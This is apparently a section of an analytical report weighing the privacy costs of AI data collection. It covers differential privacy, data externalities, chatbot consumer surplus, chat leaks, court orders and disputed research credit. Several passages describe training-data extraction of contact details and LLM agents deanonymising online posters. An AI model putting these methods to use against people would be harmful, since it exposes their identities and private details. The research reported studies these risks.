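Kasy, an economist, describes a case in which nobody has a reason to withhold their data, yet many people may regret that everyone shared it. The case involves differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the results of an analysis. NIST, the US standards agency, calls differential privacy a way to quantify the privacy risk to people whose information appears in a dataset.

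Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except for one person's record. An analysis M is differentially private if, for any set of results R:

probability that M(D) is in R ≤ e^ε × probability that M(D′) is in R

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, including a woman's record can multiply the chance of any result by at most e^ε, or about 1.11. A result that had a 10 per cent chance of appearing without her record then has at most about an 11 per cent chance with it.

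An analyst can achieve this by adding random noise. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 job applicants say they expect to care for children or elderly parents. Software adds or subtracts a random number, typically around 10, and reports 3,008. Nobody can tell from this figure what any one applicant said, but it still shows that about 30 per cent expect to be carers.

In the hypothetical case in Kasy, *Individual property rights or collective democratic governance?*, employers want to avoid hiring future carers, so applicants are reluctant to reveal their plans. A differentially private system then lets them answer at almost no risk to themselves. Once they all answer, the employer can learn which publicly available facts go with caring responsibilities. Kasy writes the prediction as:

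Ŷ = X · β

Here X is an applicant's public details, such as age or address, β is the weight the system has learned to give each detail, and Ŷ is the predicted chance that the applicant will become a carer. One applicant's answer hardly changes β, so withholding it wouldn't protect her. But with many applicants' answers, the employer can make a good guess about each applicant and reject the likely carers, including those who never answered.

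Kasy concludes that differential privacy can leave people worse off as a group, because it removes their reason to withhold data. He compares it to subsidising carbon emissions to compensate people for climate change. By contrast, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists differential privacy among the remedies for data externalities. Kasy has the better argument about the applicants, since differential privacy is designed to let analysts learn patterns of this kind.

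Differential privacy researchers would answer that learning such patterns does not invade anyone's privacy. Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues made this argument in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021), during a dispute about the US census. In their example, medical studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who knows that Mr S smokes can conclude that he has a higher risk. The researchers who discovered the link before he was born did not violate his privacy. Bun and colleagues write that to say otherwise is "to define science to be a privacy attack".

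That is a good argument about privacy, but people can be harmed without any invasion of their privacy. For example, a woman might lose an interview because an employer predicted that she would have children, or an algorithm might give her a lower credit rating.

Kasy's claim that applicants lose as a group is less certain. If the employer interviews the same number of people either way, every place that a likely carer loses goes to another applicant. The whole group would be worse off if, for example, most applicants would give up a slightly better chance of an interview now to avoid the risk of exclusion later. Kasy proposes letting the people concerned decide together how organisations may use their data, perhaps through randomly chosen citizens' councils.

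Differential privacy is more useful against memorisation. *VaultGemma* (2025) presents a language model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start, the largest such model with publicly available weights. The researchers detected no memorised training text, but the model was less capable than models trained without it.

Differential privacy can make a model much less accurate. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), a small Llama model scored 90 per cent on a news-sorting test after ordinary fine-tuning (further training for a particular task), but between 75 and 77 per cent with differential privacy. On a harder test of whether one sentence follows from another, its score fell from 80 per cent to between 46 and 48 per cent. The loss may be smaller with larger models and datasets, but this protection would probably still make chatbots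 somewhat worse.

### When other people's data helps

Other people's data can also benefit a person. A driver who shares her location helps others avoid a traffic jam, and a patient's records may help a doctor treat someone with the same illness. Bergemann and colleagues say that the sign of a data externality is "not clear a priori", and their model shows what it depends on when a company uses the data to set prices:

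effect of others' sharing on a consumer = ½ × (what she learns about her own tastes) − ⅜ × (what the seller learns about her from other people's data)

Both quantities are shares of the variation in what the product is worth to her, and the fractions come from the model's assumptions about demand. Suppose that very many people with identical tastes share their data, so that she and the seller both learn exactly what the product is worth to her. If she already knew a share g of this from her own experience, the effect is ½ × (1 − g) − ⅜, or ⅛ − g/2, which is positive only if g is below a quarter. Other people's data may therefore benefit someone choosing an unfamiliar gadget, but if she is buying her usual coffee, it mostly helps the seller charge her more.

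In another of their cases, one patient's data always helps the others. Patients differ in how much they need a treatment, but all misjudge its risks in the same way. Other patients' data helps each patient correct this mistake without revealing to the seller how much that patient needs the treatment.

Sun (2026), in *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data*, finds that a single disclosure can help some people and hurt others. In Sun's example, an insurer can charge a customer 1 or 3, and it charges 3 if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the customer values the policy highly. Suppose a shop tells the insurer about one of the shop's customers. This could raise the insurer's estimate of that chance for a similar person from 30 to 36 per cent, increasing her price from 1 to 3, and lower it for someone else from 36 to 30 per cent, cutting his price from 3 to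 1. A person whose estimate moves from 10 to 20 per cent still pays 1.

In Sun's model, the effect disappears when sellers compete perfectly, because they can't charge more than their costs whatever they know about a customer. When sellers have some power over prices, Sun finds that the best policy in the model is to let each customer decide whether a seller may use another person's record to set her price. This works better than either a ban or no rules, but it assumes that customers can tell whether agreeing would lower their price.

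### What users get back

Many users get something valuable in return for their data. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month for a sum chosen at random between $1 and $500. From the answers of 1,908 people in March 2026, they estimated that users would want $124.50 on average. This is far above the median of about $11 because a minority of users value chatbots very highly.

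The researchers multiply the average value per user by the number of users to estimate the total benefit, known as consumer surplus. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, it reached $183 billion a year in the United States in July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier. The value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the latest growth came from new users.

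These amounts could easily exceed what users lose. In the 100-person example, anyone who received a free service worth more than 0.99 would gain overall, even though the buyer paid almost nothing for the data. Defenders of the no-cost claim can therefore argue that most users are like the tenant with the cheaper rent, whose lost Saturdays were a gross cost but who had no net cost after her saving.

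However, the $183 billion measures the value of having chatbots, and they need a figure for the gain from data collection. That gain is only the part of the value that would disappear if developers did not use people's data without asking, and the survey does not separate that part from the rest. Its size depends on how much worse a chatbot would be if it were trained on licensed text and volunteers' conversations instead. If the chatbot were almost as good, most of the $183 billion would remain.

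The estimates also leave out most data externalities, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge for side effects in general. Someone who gives up chatbots for a month is still just as exposed to predictions based on other people's data, so their answer doesn't include that loss. The survey figure may also be too high, because nobody had to give up a chatbot and people may have exaggerated, or too low, because 12 per cent refused even $500 and the researchers counted nothing above that sum.

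Losses and benefits also have to be counted over the same number of people. *The Price of Ignorance* (2026), which models how a company might pay people to leave their data in an AI system, treats the system's accuracy as a public good. Each person can withdraw their data, gain some privacy and rely on others to keep the system accurate, but if everyone did so, the system would get worse for everyone. One person's data therefore adds almost nothing to either the benefits or the losses. Defenders of data collection make a mistake if they weigh the full value of a chatbot against the tiny loss from one person's data, as do critics who weigh the losses from everyone's data against the tiny improvement from one person's.

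For a given person, the proper comparison is:

net effect = (benefits that depend on everyone's data) + (any payment) − (losses from everyone's data)

Companies pay most chatbot users almost nothing for their data. ChatGPT users who switch off training keep the same service, so OpenAI isn't offering the service in exchange for permission to train. Whether sharing data leaves a person better or worse off therefore depends on how much the data improves the service, how much it reveals about her, and whether those who use it want to help her or to charge her more or turn her away.

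The balance of gains and losses will differ from person to person. A programmer who uses a chatbot all day probably gains far more than she loses. A job applicant who has never used one gets none of the $183 billion, and an employer may still reject him because of what other people disclosed. He might gain in other ways, such as if his doctor uses software trained on other patients' scans, but the programmer's benefits don't make up for his loss.

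## Injuries that can be traced to collected data

Hardly anyone can name a loss that AI data collection has caused them, and the fourth premise of the no-cost claim relies on this. But people injured by collected data often have no way to find out, so the number of known cases is a poor guide to the number of injuries.

The legal scholars Duffourc, Gerke and Kollnig list four ways in which using personal data in generative AI can harm people. It can disclose their details to a wide audience, help others profile them, produce false information about them, and make it harder for them to keep their data private. Researchers have repeatedly shown that these harms are possible. Journalists, courts and companies have documented some cases in which they happened to real people, but almost nobody has measured what those people lost.

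Some injuries come from storing data, and others come from training models on it. If a company deleted all its stored chats, hackers could no longer steal them and courts could no longer demand them, but a model already trained on them could still repeat what it had memorised.

### Personal details that models repeat

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and later found that larger models memorise more. Research from 2022 showed that a filter that blocks every word-for-word copy can still let slightly altered versions through, according to *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026).

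*Leak It* (2026) measured leaks of contact details in Pythia, a family of openly published models with public training data. The researchers took 500 training documents, 300 containing an email address and 200 a telephone number. They gave each model the text just before the address or number and let it continue 32 times. They counted a leak only if the model produced the exact detail at least once and did not also produce it after text from a different document. The second condition excluded addresses so common that a model might write them anywhere.

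| Type of document | Leaks, smallest model | Leaks, largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 4.0% | 12.1% |
| Computer code and similar files | 12.6% | 35.8% |

For the largest model, that is about 83 of the 500 documents, or one in six. The test assumes someone who already has the text next to the detail, and who may well have the detail too, which makes the figure less alarming. Programmers also often put their addresses in code so that people can contact them. The rates for Pythia can't be applied to ChatGPT. Commercial chatbots are far larger, which should make them memorise more, but their developers also filter the training data and train the models not to give out personal details.

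Some apparent leaks may be correct guesses. A person's name and employer are often enough for a model to work out their email address from the usual pattern. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) questions how much of the reported leakage is real memorisation. It found that one small multilingual model produced one exact email address in English and 12 in German, mostly after prompts with strong hints.

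Guessing can't explain all the personal details that a model gets right. For *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026), researchers further trained a model on emails from Enron, a collapsed American energy company whose messages a regulator had made public. The model reproduced 1.4 to 6.3 per cent of the email addresses and phone numbers in messages from its training data, depending on the test. In Enron messages it had not been trained on, it got at most 0.16 per cent right.

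These experiments show what a determined person can get out of a model, but not how often a chatbot gives a memorised detail to a user who wasn't looking for it, or what happened to anyone whose details came out.

In two documented incidents, chatbots produced real personal details, but neither is a clear case of memorisation. In 2021 users of Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot built from people's private messages, noticed that it was repeating real names and addresses. It chose many of its replies from a database of real sentences, so its makers could have prevented much of the leak by deleting that database. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, after ChatGPT told him that he had murdered two of his children. The story was false, but it included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. The damage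 to his reputation depends on whether ChatGPT told anyone else the same thing, which nobody knows.

### Working out who someone is

Models can also infer personal details that people never stated. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues had GPT-4 guess traits such as location, income and sex from people's Reddit posts, and its first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether AI agents could go further and put a name to an account. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed names, links and usernames from a summary of each person's posts, then asked an agent with access to web search who the person was. It named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and mostly declined to answer for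 the rest. Researchers describe such results with two measures:

recall = correct names / all targets = 226/338 = 67%

precision = correct names / all names given = 226/(226 + 25) = 90%

On two smaller sets of Reddit users, recall was between 25 and 52 per cent and precision between 72 and 90 per cent.

Most anonymous accounts would be harder to identify because people who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide and probably leave more clues, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge. For ethical reasons, they did not try to unmask anonymous users of either site. They did test the method on interviews that Anthropic had conducted with 125 scientists and published after removing some identifying details. The agent named 11 of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, and the researchers judged nine of the names to be correct. They could not confirm every match, but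 at least 7 per cent of the 125 scientists appear to have lost the anonymity that the editing was meant to give them.

A skilled investigator could have followed the same clues, but the agent is cheaper, at $1 to $4 per profile. Someone could try to identify 1,000 members of a support forum for at most $4,000, whereas few people would pay an investigator to spend hours on each member.

The agent's 25 wrong answers could also harm people. A stalker or an employer who trusted the agent would target the wrong person one time in ten, and that person might never have posted anything. The error rate would probably be higher on a forum where many members have no public profile to find.

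The agent can read public posts on the live web, so deleting stored chats or removing someone's posts from the training data would not prevent this kind of injury. Training contributes only by making the model capable enough to do the search.

The largest exposure of this kind in 2026 involved voting records. Ballot scanners in the US state of Georgia shuffle their electronic records so that nobody can tell who cast which vote. In 2022, researchers disclosed a flaw that lets someone undo the shuffling. *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot* (CITP Blog, 2026) describes how Max Springer of Princeton University, who is not a security researcher, used AI tools and public records to exploit the flaw within a few hours. Springer recovered the order of 1.5 million ballots from the May 2026 primary, 98.9 per cent of those cast in person. In some counties, comparing that order with public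 records of when people voted could reveal how everyone who used the vote centres had voted.

Brumback (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *The secret ballot has been an article of faith in US elections*, that many other places with the same equipment had already installed a software update that fixes the flaw. J. Alex Halderman, one of the experts who found it, said that AI can now do all the technical work of exploiting such weaknesses. In *Officials must rebuild public confidence in electoral procedures* (Glover, 2026), a Georgia voter says he had been confident that his choices would stay private even if his friends pressed him. So far, he and others have lost only that confidence, because Springer was demonstrating the flaw and not trying to expose anyone.

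The state of Georgia collected these records, so the case is not an injury from AI data collection. Its shuffled ballots seemed anonymous when the state began releasing them, but they became easier to trace as the tools improved. The same could happen to the conversations that OpenAI separates from users' accounts and keeps after the users delete the originals.

### Leaked and publicly indexed chats

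On January 29, 2026, 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reported that the phone app Chat & Ask AI had left users' messages exposed. According to the version reproduced in *Millions of peoples' privacy rights reportedly compromised in AI apps data breach* (Maiberg, 2026), an independent security researcher known as Harry was able to open 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. Some users had asked the app how to kill themselves painlessly, and others had asked it to write suicide notes.

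Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) explains that the app is a "wrapper", which passes users' questions to models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The app's maker, Codeway, kept its own copy of the chats, so even a user who had carefully checked OpenAI's privacy policy might have been exposed. A badly configured database caused the leak, and Codeway fixed it as soon as Harry reported it, according to Make Tech Easier's *Think Your AI Chats Are Private?*.

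Other apps had similar weaknesses. The OECD's *AI Apps on Apple App Store Leak Data of Millions of Users* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident database, reports that the security firm CovertLabs found leaks in 196 of 198 iPhone apps, most of them AI apps. It puts the Chat & Ask AI leak at 406 million records from 18 million users. The two counts don't match, so only their rough size is reliable.

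Exposure on this scale is well documented, but the resulting losses are not. Harry wanted the company to fix the problem and meant no harm, but it is hard to know whether someone less scrupulous had copied the messages first. On the access account, the users whose messages Harry read lost some privacy if he could tell who they were, while the others faced only a risk. A user who had written about suicide might reasonably consider that risk a serious injury in itself.

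Some users have published their conversations by accident. In July 2025 *Fast Company* found about 4,500 ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results. Users had created links to share them and ticked a box that let search engines find them, apparently without always understanding what the box did. OpenAI removed the option within a day or so. The following month *Forbes* counted more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot, in search results. Grok's users had pressed a "share" button without a clear warning that search engines could index the page.

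All these injuries came from storing the conversations, and they would have happened even if nobody had trained a model on them. Opting out of training therefore reduces a user's risk from this kind of leak only if it also shortens how long the company keeps the chats, as it does at Anthropic.

### Courts and police

A court can order a company to keep chats that its users want deleted. The *New York Times* is suing OpenAI for training on its articles, which OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* defends as fair use. In May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in the case, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have erased, including those that users had deleted. The order applied to new conversations until late September. During those months, OpenAI kept deleted chats that it had told users would disappear within 30 days.

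In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper's side 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and in January 2026 a district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order. OpenAI had objected that almost none of the conversations were relevant to the case. The court limited who could see the conversations and how they could be used, so the danger to any one user was probably small. But the users were not parties to the lawsuit, and removing names does not always hide who is speaking, as the scientists' interviews show.

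People's conversations with AI chatbots can be used against them in criminal cases. In October 2025 US prosecutors cited ChatGPT prompts in their case against a man they accused of starting the Palisades fire in Los Angeles. In February 2026 Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled that legal privilege did not protect a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude about his own defence. Such use of chat records is one of the few injuries that anyone can trace with confidence, because a defendant learns what evidence the prosecution has and where it came from.

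Whether such cases count against data collection depends partly on whether the defendant is guilty. Someone who goes to prison because of a truthful chat log is worse off, but most people would not see that as a reason to delete the log. Investigators can use the same powers to obtain the data of innocent people, whose private worries may look suspicious. Known cases are few compared with the number of users. OpenAI reported receiving 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024 and disclosing information from 132 accounts in response. Those figures are two years old and cover only one company.

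### Prices and advertisements

Like OpenAI, Meta uses chats to choose advertisements. It began using people's conversations with its AI assistant this way in most countries in December 2025. An advertisement is not a loss in itself, and a relevant one may be useful. It becomes an injury if it exploits a weakness, such as when someone asks a chatbot for help with debts and then takes out an expensive loan advertised in the chatbot. This is plausible, but to trace the loss to the chat, the borrower would have to know why the advertisement appeared.

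Higher prices would be easier to measure. For someone who would have bought the same amount anyway, the loss is:

loss = (personalised price − price without the data) × quantity bought

The result is negative for anyone whom the data helps to a discount. The difficulty is that a shopper sees only the personalised price.

In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, published early findings that firms that help shops set prices could use a person's location, browsing history and mouse movements. In December 2025 Consumer Reports and the Groundwork Collaborative, two American advocacy groups, published an experiment in which 437 volunteers looked up the same groceries on the delivery service Instacart at the same time. About three quarters of the items had more than one price, and some shoppers saw prices up to 23 per cent higher than others did. Instacart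 said it had varied prices at random and had not used personal data. It ended the tests later that month.

The experiment showed that shoppers saw different prices, but not that personal data caused the differences. Neither inquiry was about chatbot conversations. To trace a higher price to a chat, investigators would need to compare shoppers who differed only in what they had told a chatbot. King's example of a heart patient whose request for recipes eventually reaches an insurer therefore remains hypothetical.

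### Keeping things from a chatbot

People who expect to be watched may stop looking things up. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by about a fifth after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American internet surveillance in June 2013. Most of the readers who stayed away were presumably curious and not dangerous, so they lost information without anyone using their data against them.

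That study was about governments and an encyclopedia. There is less evidence about chatbots, and it is mixed. Pew found that worry about personal information helps keep some people away from chatbots, but many of Tran's participants had discussed their health with ChatGPT. Neither survey covered the questions that people decided not to ask.

At the median value of about $11 a month that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, someone who avoids chatbots out of worry might lose roughly $130 of benefit a year. Most of these people probably value chatbots less than users do, and many would avoid them even without the worry.

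Unlike the other injuries, self-censorship depends on what people believe. If a company deleted its logs, this would reduce self-censorship only among people who heard about the deletion and believed it. As with the photographers who uploaded less, someone who claims that privacy loss does individuals no harm can blame the loss on the person's own worry only if that worry is unfounded. Leaks and court orders have happened, so the worry has some basis.

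### Buckmaster's drafts and OpenAI's proof

Two disputes in the autumn of 2026 show how hard it is to trace an injury to training, even for experts who know exactly what they typed. The first involved two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They had spent almost a year working on equations that describe how fluids move, using Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. They made their breakthrough on August 15 (Willison 2026, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*).

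On September 8, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, after 88 hours of work. The agents proved that a fluid's speed can grow without limit in a finite time under a smooth outside force. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working towards the same result. They had proved a related result about fluids without viscosity and hastily published it the day before OpenAI's announcement.

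Buckmaster said he had put all the project's drafts into Codex and asked OpenAI staff whether the model had trained on them or had access to them. They told him it did not look up user data, but he got no answer when he asked again about training. He wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data and that he was not accusing anyone.

OpenAI denied seeing the pair's work. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), it said that "no specific user data was accessed in order to solve this problem". It also said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. A day later, it told the *New York Times* that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts of the previous two months to have influenced the system in any way, including through training, according to Smithsonian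 Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

The later denial covers the August breakthrough, the most important material, but not the drafts from earlier in the project, when progress was slower. OpenAI's first statement left open only the use of de-identified data. De-identification can protect a patient who asks a medical question, but it would not have protected Buckmaster, because someone else could still use the whole idea in a proof after his name was removed.

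The two pieces of work are similar in some respects and different in others. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's solution to the full problem followed a method like the one the two mathematicians were using, but that its agents solved the related problem without viscosity by completely different means. There are at least four possible explanations for the similarity:

- The agents found the method independently. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already published the work on which Buckmaster and Alpöge built, and the agents could search a stored copy of the web.
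- Someone at OpenAI heard about the approach from another person. The company acknowledges that rumours prompted its effort, though it denies having seen the pair's work.
- Someone at OpenAI looked at the Codex sessions, which the company denies.
- The drafts influenced the model during training, which the company calls impossible for the last two months of prompts.

A mathematician can't tell these explanations apart by comparing the finished proofs. Records of the model's training data would help a great deal, but OpenAI holds them. The ideal test would be to train the same model again without Buckmaster's drafts and see whether it still solved the problem. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI said solving it cost millions of dollars. The test would add the cost of retraining. One failure would still prove little, because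 agents don't take the same path every time.

Buckmaster suffered one clear loss. He and Alpöge had wanted to spend weeks making their papers readable, but they rushed them out in a form that embarrassed him. But competition and rumour are enough to explain the rush, whatever happened to his data.

### The Copenhagen team's enzymes

The second dispute began on September 23, when Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported a discovery in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 Claude agents searched a database for 21 hours and found the gene for an enzyme next to a long series of repeated DNA. The pattern resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used method of gene editing, but nobody yet knows what the new system does.

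Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes as Anthropic for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published its findings but had shared them with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre had also kept drafts of his doctoral dissertation in a private Claude account. He described Anthropic's result as "essentially the same finding" and feared that the company had used the team's findings to train later models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), which draws on reporting by the *New York Times*.

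Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its biology team could not see those transcripts. Since 2025, the company's consumer terms have allowed it to train on chats unless the user opts out. The terms permit this training but don't show whether it happened, so outsiders can't use them to confirm or refute the denial.

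Yoon, Athukoralage and four colleagues, all at Anthropic, report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that records of the agents' work show Claude reading the DNA directly and recognising the unusual repeats. This makes it less likely that Claude recalled someone's manuscript. Training could still have influenced the discovery, because a model that had read about such repeats might notice them more quickly, and the record of its search would look much the same.

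Other explanations are at least as plausible as a leak through training. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told the *New York Times* that many researchers knew about these systems. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Mestre, in an interview with CNN, did not allege that Anthropic had deliberately taken his work and conceded that he could not show it had been used. He thought it more likely that Anthropic had understated how much people guided the search.

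Mestre and Buckmaster each gave unpublished ideas to an AI tool whose maker later announced something similar. Neither account establishes whether the company used the researcher's data. Both companies have denied the link, and they hold most of the evidence that could test their denials. Mestre has decided to stop using Claude altogether, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. He gives up a tool he found useful, whether or not his suspicion is correct.

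### Whether few traced injuries means few injuries

The number of traced injuries depends on how many people notice a loss and can show where it came from, as well as on how many injuries there are:

traced injuries = all injuries × share of victims who notice × share of those who can show the cause

The same number of traced injuries can result from very different numbers of actual injuries. Suppose that data collection injured 100,000 people, that one in a hundred noticed, and that one in a hundred of those could show the cause. Ten injuries would be traced, the same number as if data collection had injured only 20 people, all of whom noticed and half of whom could show the cause. These numbers are invented, but the share of injured people who notice and the share of those who can show the cause clearly differ a great deal from one kind of injury to another.

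| Injury | Would deleting stored chats prevent it? | How the victim might find out |
|---|---|---|
| A model repeats someone's memorised details | No, once training is finished | Somebody sees the reply and tells them |
| An agent names the writer of anonymous public posts | No | Someone who learns the name contacts or exposes them |
| An outsider gets hold of stored chats | Yes | The company or the press reports it, or a blackmailer writes |
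| Prosecutors obtain chats | Yes | The defence sees the evidence |
| A shop charges more because of a chat | Partly, since a profile drawn from it may survive | Many shoppers compare prices at the same moment |
| A model benefits from an unpublished idea | Only if the company deletes it before training | A similar result appears, but its cause stays unclear |

For some of these injuries, the lack of known victims is evidence for the no-cost claim. If strangers often used leaked chats for blackmail, the victims would know, because the blackmailer would quote their own words to them. Shame would keep many of them quiet, but a single leak has exposed tens of millions of people, so if such blackmail were common, there should be many known cases by now. There should also be many known cases if chatbots regularly led to harassment by giving out memorised phone numbers. Serious, visible injuries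 are therefore probably rare among the hundreds of millions of people whose data AI companies hold.

The argument fails for injuries that look like ordinary bad luck. A job applicant who gets no interview, a customer who pays 5 per cent more and a scientist whose rival publishes first can all think of explanations other than collected data, one of which is usually correct. If collected data were to blame, their situation would look the same to them and to everyone else. The lack of traced cases therefore gives almost no information about how common such injuries are, and neither critics nor defenders of the fourth premise can assume that they are common or rare.

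Better records would reduce the uncertainty. If a developer logged which users' conversations entered each training run, it could tell Buckmaster or Mestre whether theirs were included, though not what difference they made. If shops had to disclose when they used personal data to set a price, customers could find out without recruiting 437 volunteers. Until companies keep and share such records, the people best able to trace an injury will be those who work at the companies, and they have little reason to look for one.

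## Whether small losses spread over many people count as harm

The fifth premise of the no-cost claim is that whatever people lose when companies collect their data for AI is too small to count. Critics usually reply that the loss is a diffuse harm, spread so thinly over many people that each share is small or hard to trace. They disagree about where the harm lies. Some add the small losses together, and others say the damage falls on groups or the public. Still others say that taking data without permission wrongs people whether or not it harms them.

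### Losses that nobody notices

A single small loss plausibly does not count as harm. A user who sees one irrelevant advertisement, or wonders for two seconds whether anyone will read a message, has no serious complaint. Courts also need some cut-off, because two seconds of unease would not justify the time and money a hearing takes.

But people can fail to notice a large loss, such as the total extra they spend by paying slightly higher prices for years. The premise can cover only losses that people would still consider trivial if they were fully informed.

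Ben-Shahar points out in *Data Pollution* (2018) that when hackers steal consumers' financial records, the consumers bear only a small fraction of the cost, because US law and insurance policies protect them from most of the fraud. Suppose a thief takes $1,000 from a woman's account. Her bank refunds her and recovers the money by charging each of its 100,000 customers one cent more. If unnoticeable losses don't count as harm, the theft has harmed none of the customers.

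A defender can rightly reply that this is the purpose of insurance, since losing a cent hurts each customer much less than losing $1,000 would hurt the woman. But the customers together are still $1,000 poorer, and a thousand such thefts would cost each of them $10.

### Adding small losses together

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that effects too small to perceive can still matter morally. He imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom inflicts severe pain on one victim by pressing a button a thousand times. No single press makes a difference that the victim can feel. The torturers then switch to pressing a button only once each, but each press adds one imperceptible step to the pain of all thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, yet no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it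 is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if nobody could perceive the effect of that act alone.

This argument works well for a person whose data goes to many organisations. Citron and Solove (2022), in *Privacy Harms*, give the example of unwanted email, which is a minor inconvenience when one company sends one message but a major distraction when hundreds arrive. Similarly, if fifty companies each hold data about a woman that reveals almost nothing on its own but a great deal when combined, none of them is excused by how little it holds.

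The argument works less well for a single company that takes a little from each of a billion people, because Parfit's victims are in agony, while perhaps none of the billion has lost much. Citron and Solove count these small losses as harmful too, because they add up to a large loss for society. They cite the Federal Trade Commission, which says in a policy statement that an injury can be substantial if it does "a small harm to a large number of people".

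The best objection to adding up small losses is that no one person suffers the total. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a man, Jones, trapped under equipment at a television station and getting painful electric shocks. To free him at once, the station would have to interrupt a World Cup match that millions are watching. Most people think it should free him, however many viewers there are, because no viewer would lose anything comparable to what Jones is suffering. If small losses simply added up, a large enough audience would justify leaving him there until the match ended.

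However, Scanlon's example sets many small losses against one person's agony. AI training sets them mostly against companies' revenue and users' gains from better chatbots, which are often small for each user too. Anyone who defends the data collection by refusing to add up small losses therefore can't cite the sum of those small gains in its favor.

Adding is much easier to defend when each person's small loss is a small risk of a serious injury:

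expected number of people injured = number of people × chance of injury for each

Suppose, to use an invented figure, that 100 million people each face a one-in-a-million chance that a leak will lead to blackmail or violence. We should expect about 100 of them to be seriously hurt. Each person's loss looks trivial before the leak, but afterwards those 100 have lost a great deal and almost everyone else has lost nothing. A risk too small for any user to worry about can still produce victims. Scanlon's objection does not apply to this kind of sum, because particular people suffer the harm.

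### From $2.97 a month to $3.6 billion a year

Critics who add up small losses can put a dollar figure on training, using Zou's estimate that users would pay $2.97 a month to keep their conversations out of it. Applied to 100 million users, this gives:

$2.97 × 12 = $35.64 a year for each user

$35.64 × 100,000,000 = about $3.6 billion a year

These small losses appear to add up to a large harm, but the total measures a loss only if the stated valuations are real. The survey's prices were hypothetical, and multiplying them by 100 million also multiplies any error in them. If the true value were half as high, the total would fall to about $1.8 billion.

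The calculation also assumes that a dollar lost by one person is equivalent to a dollar lost by another. People with little money may say they would pay less for privacy even if losing it would hurt them more. And an average does not reveal how the loss is distributed. Each row in this table gives the same total:

| How many of the 100 million users lose something | Loss to each of them per year |
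|---|---|
| All 100 million | $35.64 |
| 10 million | $356.40 |
| 1 million | $3,564 |

The fifth premise is most plausible if every user loses $35.64, and much less plausible if a million people each lose over $3,500. Even $35.64 is more than most people would let a company take from their bank account. The loss is probably uneven, since the most worried users in Zou's survey put a much higher value on avoiding training, but we can't tell from the survey how uneven it is.

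Finally, the $3.6 billion does not subtract what users gain from the training. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that users would want an average of $124.50 a month to give up chatbots, and $2.97 is about 2.4 per cent of that. If training on users' conversations adds more than 2.4 per cent to a chatbot's value, the average user gains overall. For the median user, who would want about $11 a month, it would have to add more than 27 per cent. Both percentages are probably too low, because they compare what people would pay with what they would accept. The calculation also leaves out people who are mentioned in conversations but do not use chatbots.

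### Data as pollution

Ben-Shahar thinks critics and defenders of data collection should both look for harm to the public rather than to the individuals who give their data. He compares data collection to industrial pollution. A driver who buys petrol may be happy with the purchase, but the exhaust affects everyone who breathes the air. Similarly, people who give a company their data may lose little or nothing themselves while the resulting database damages a public good, something everyone shares, such as national security or fair elections.

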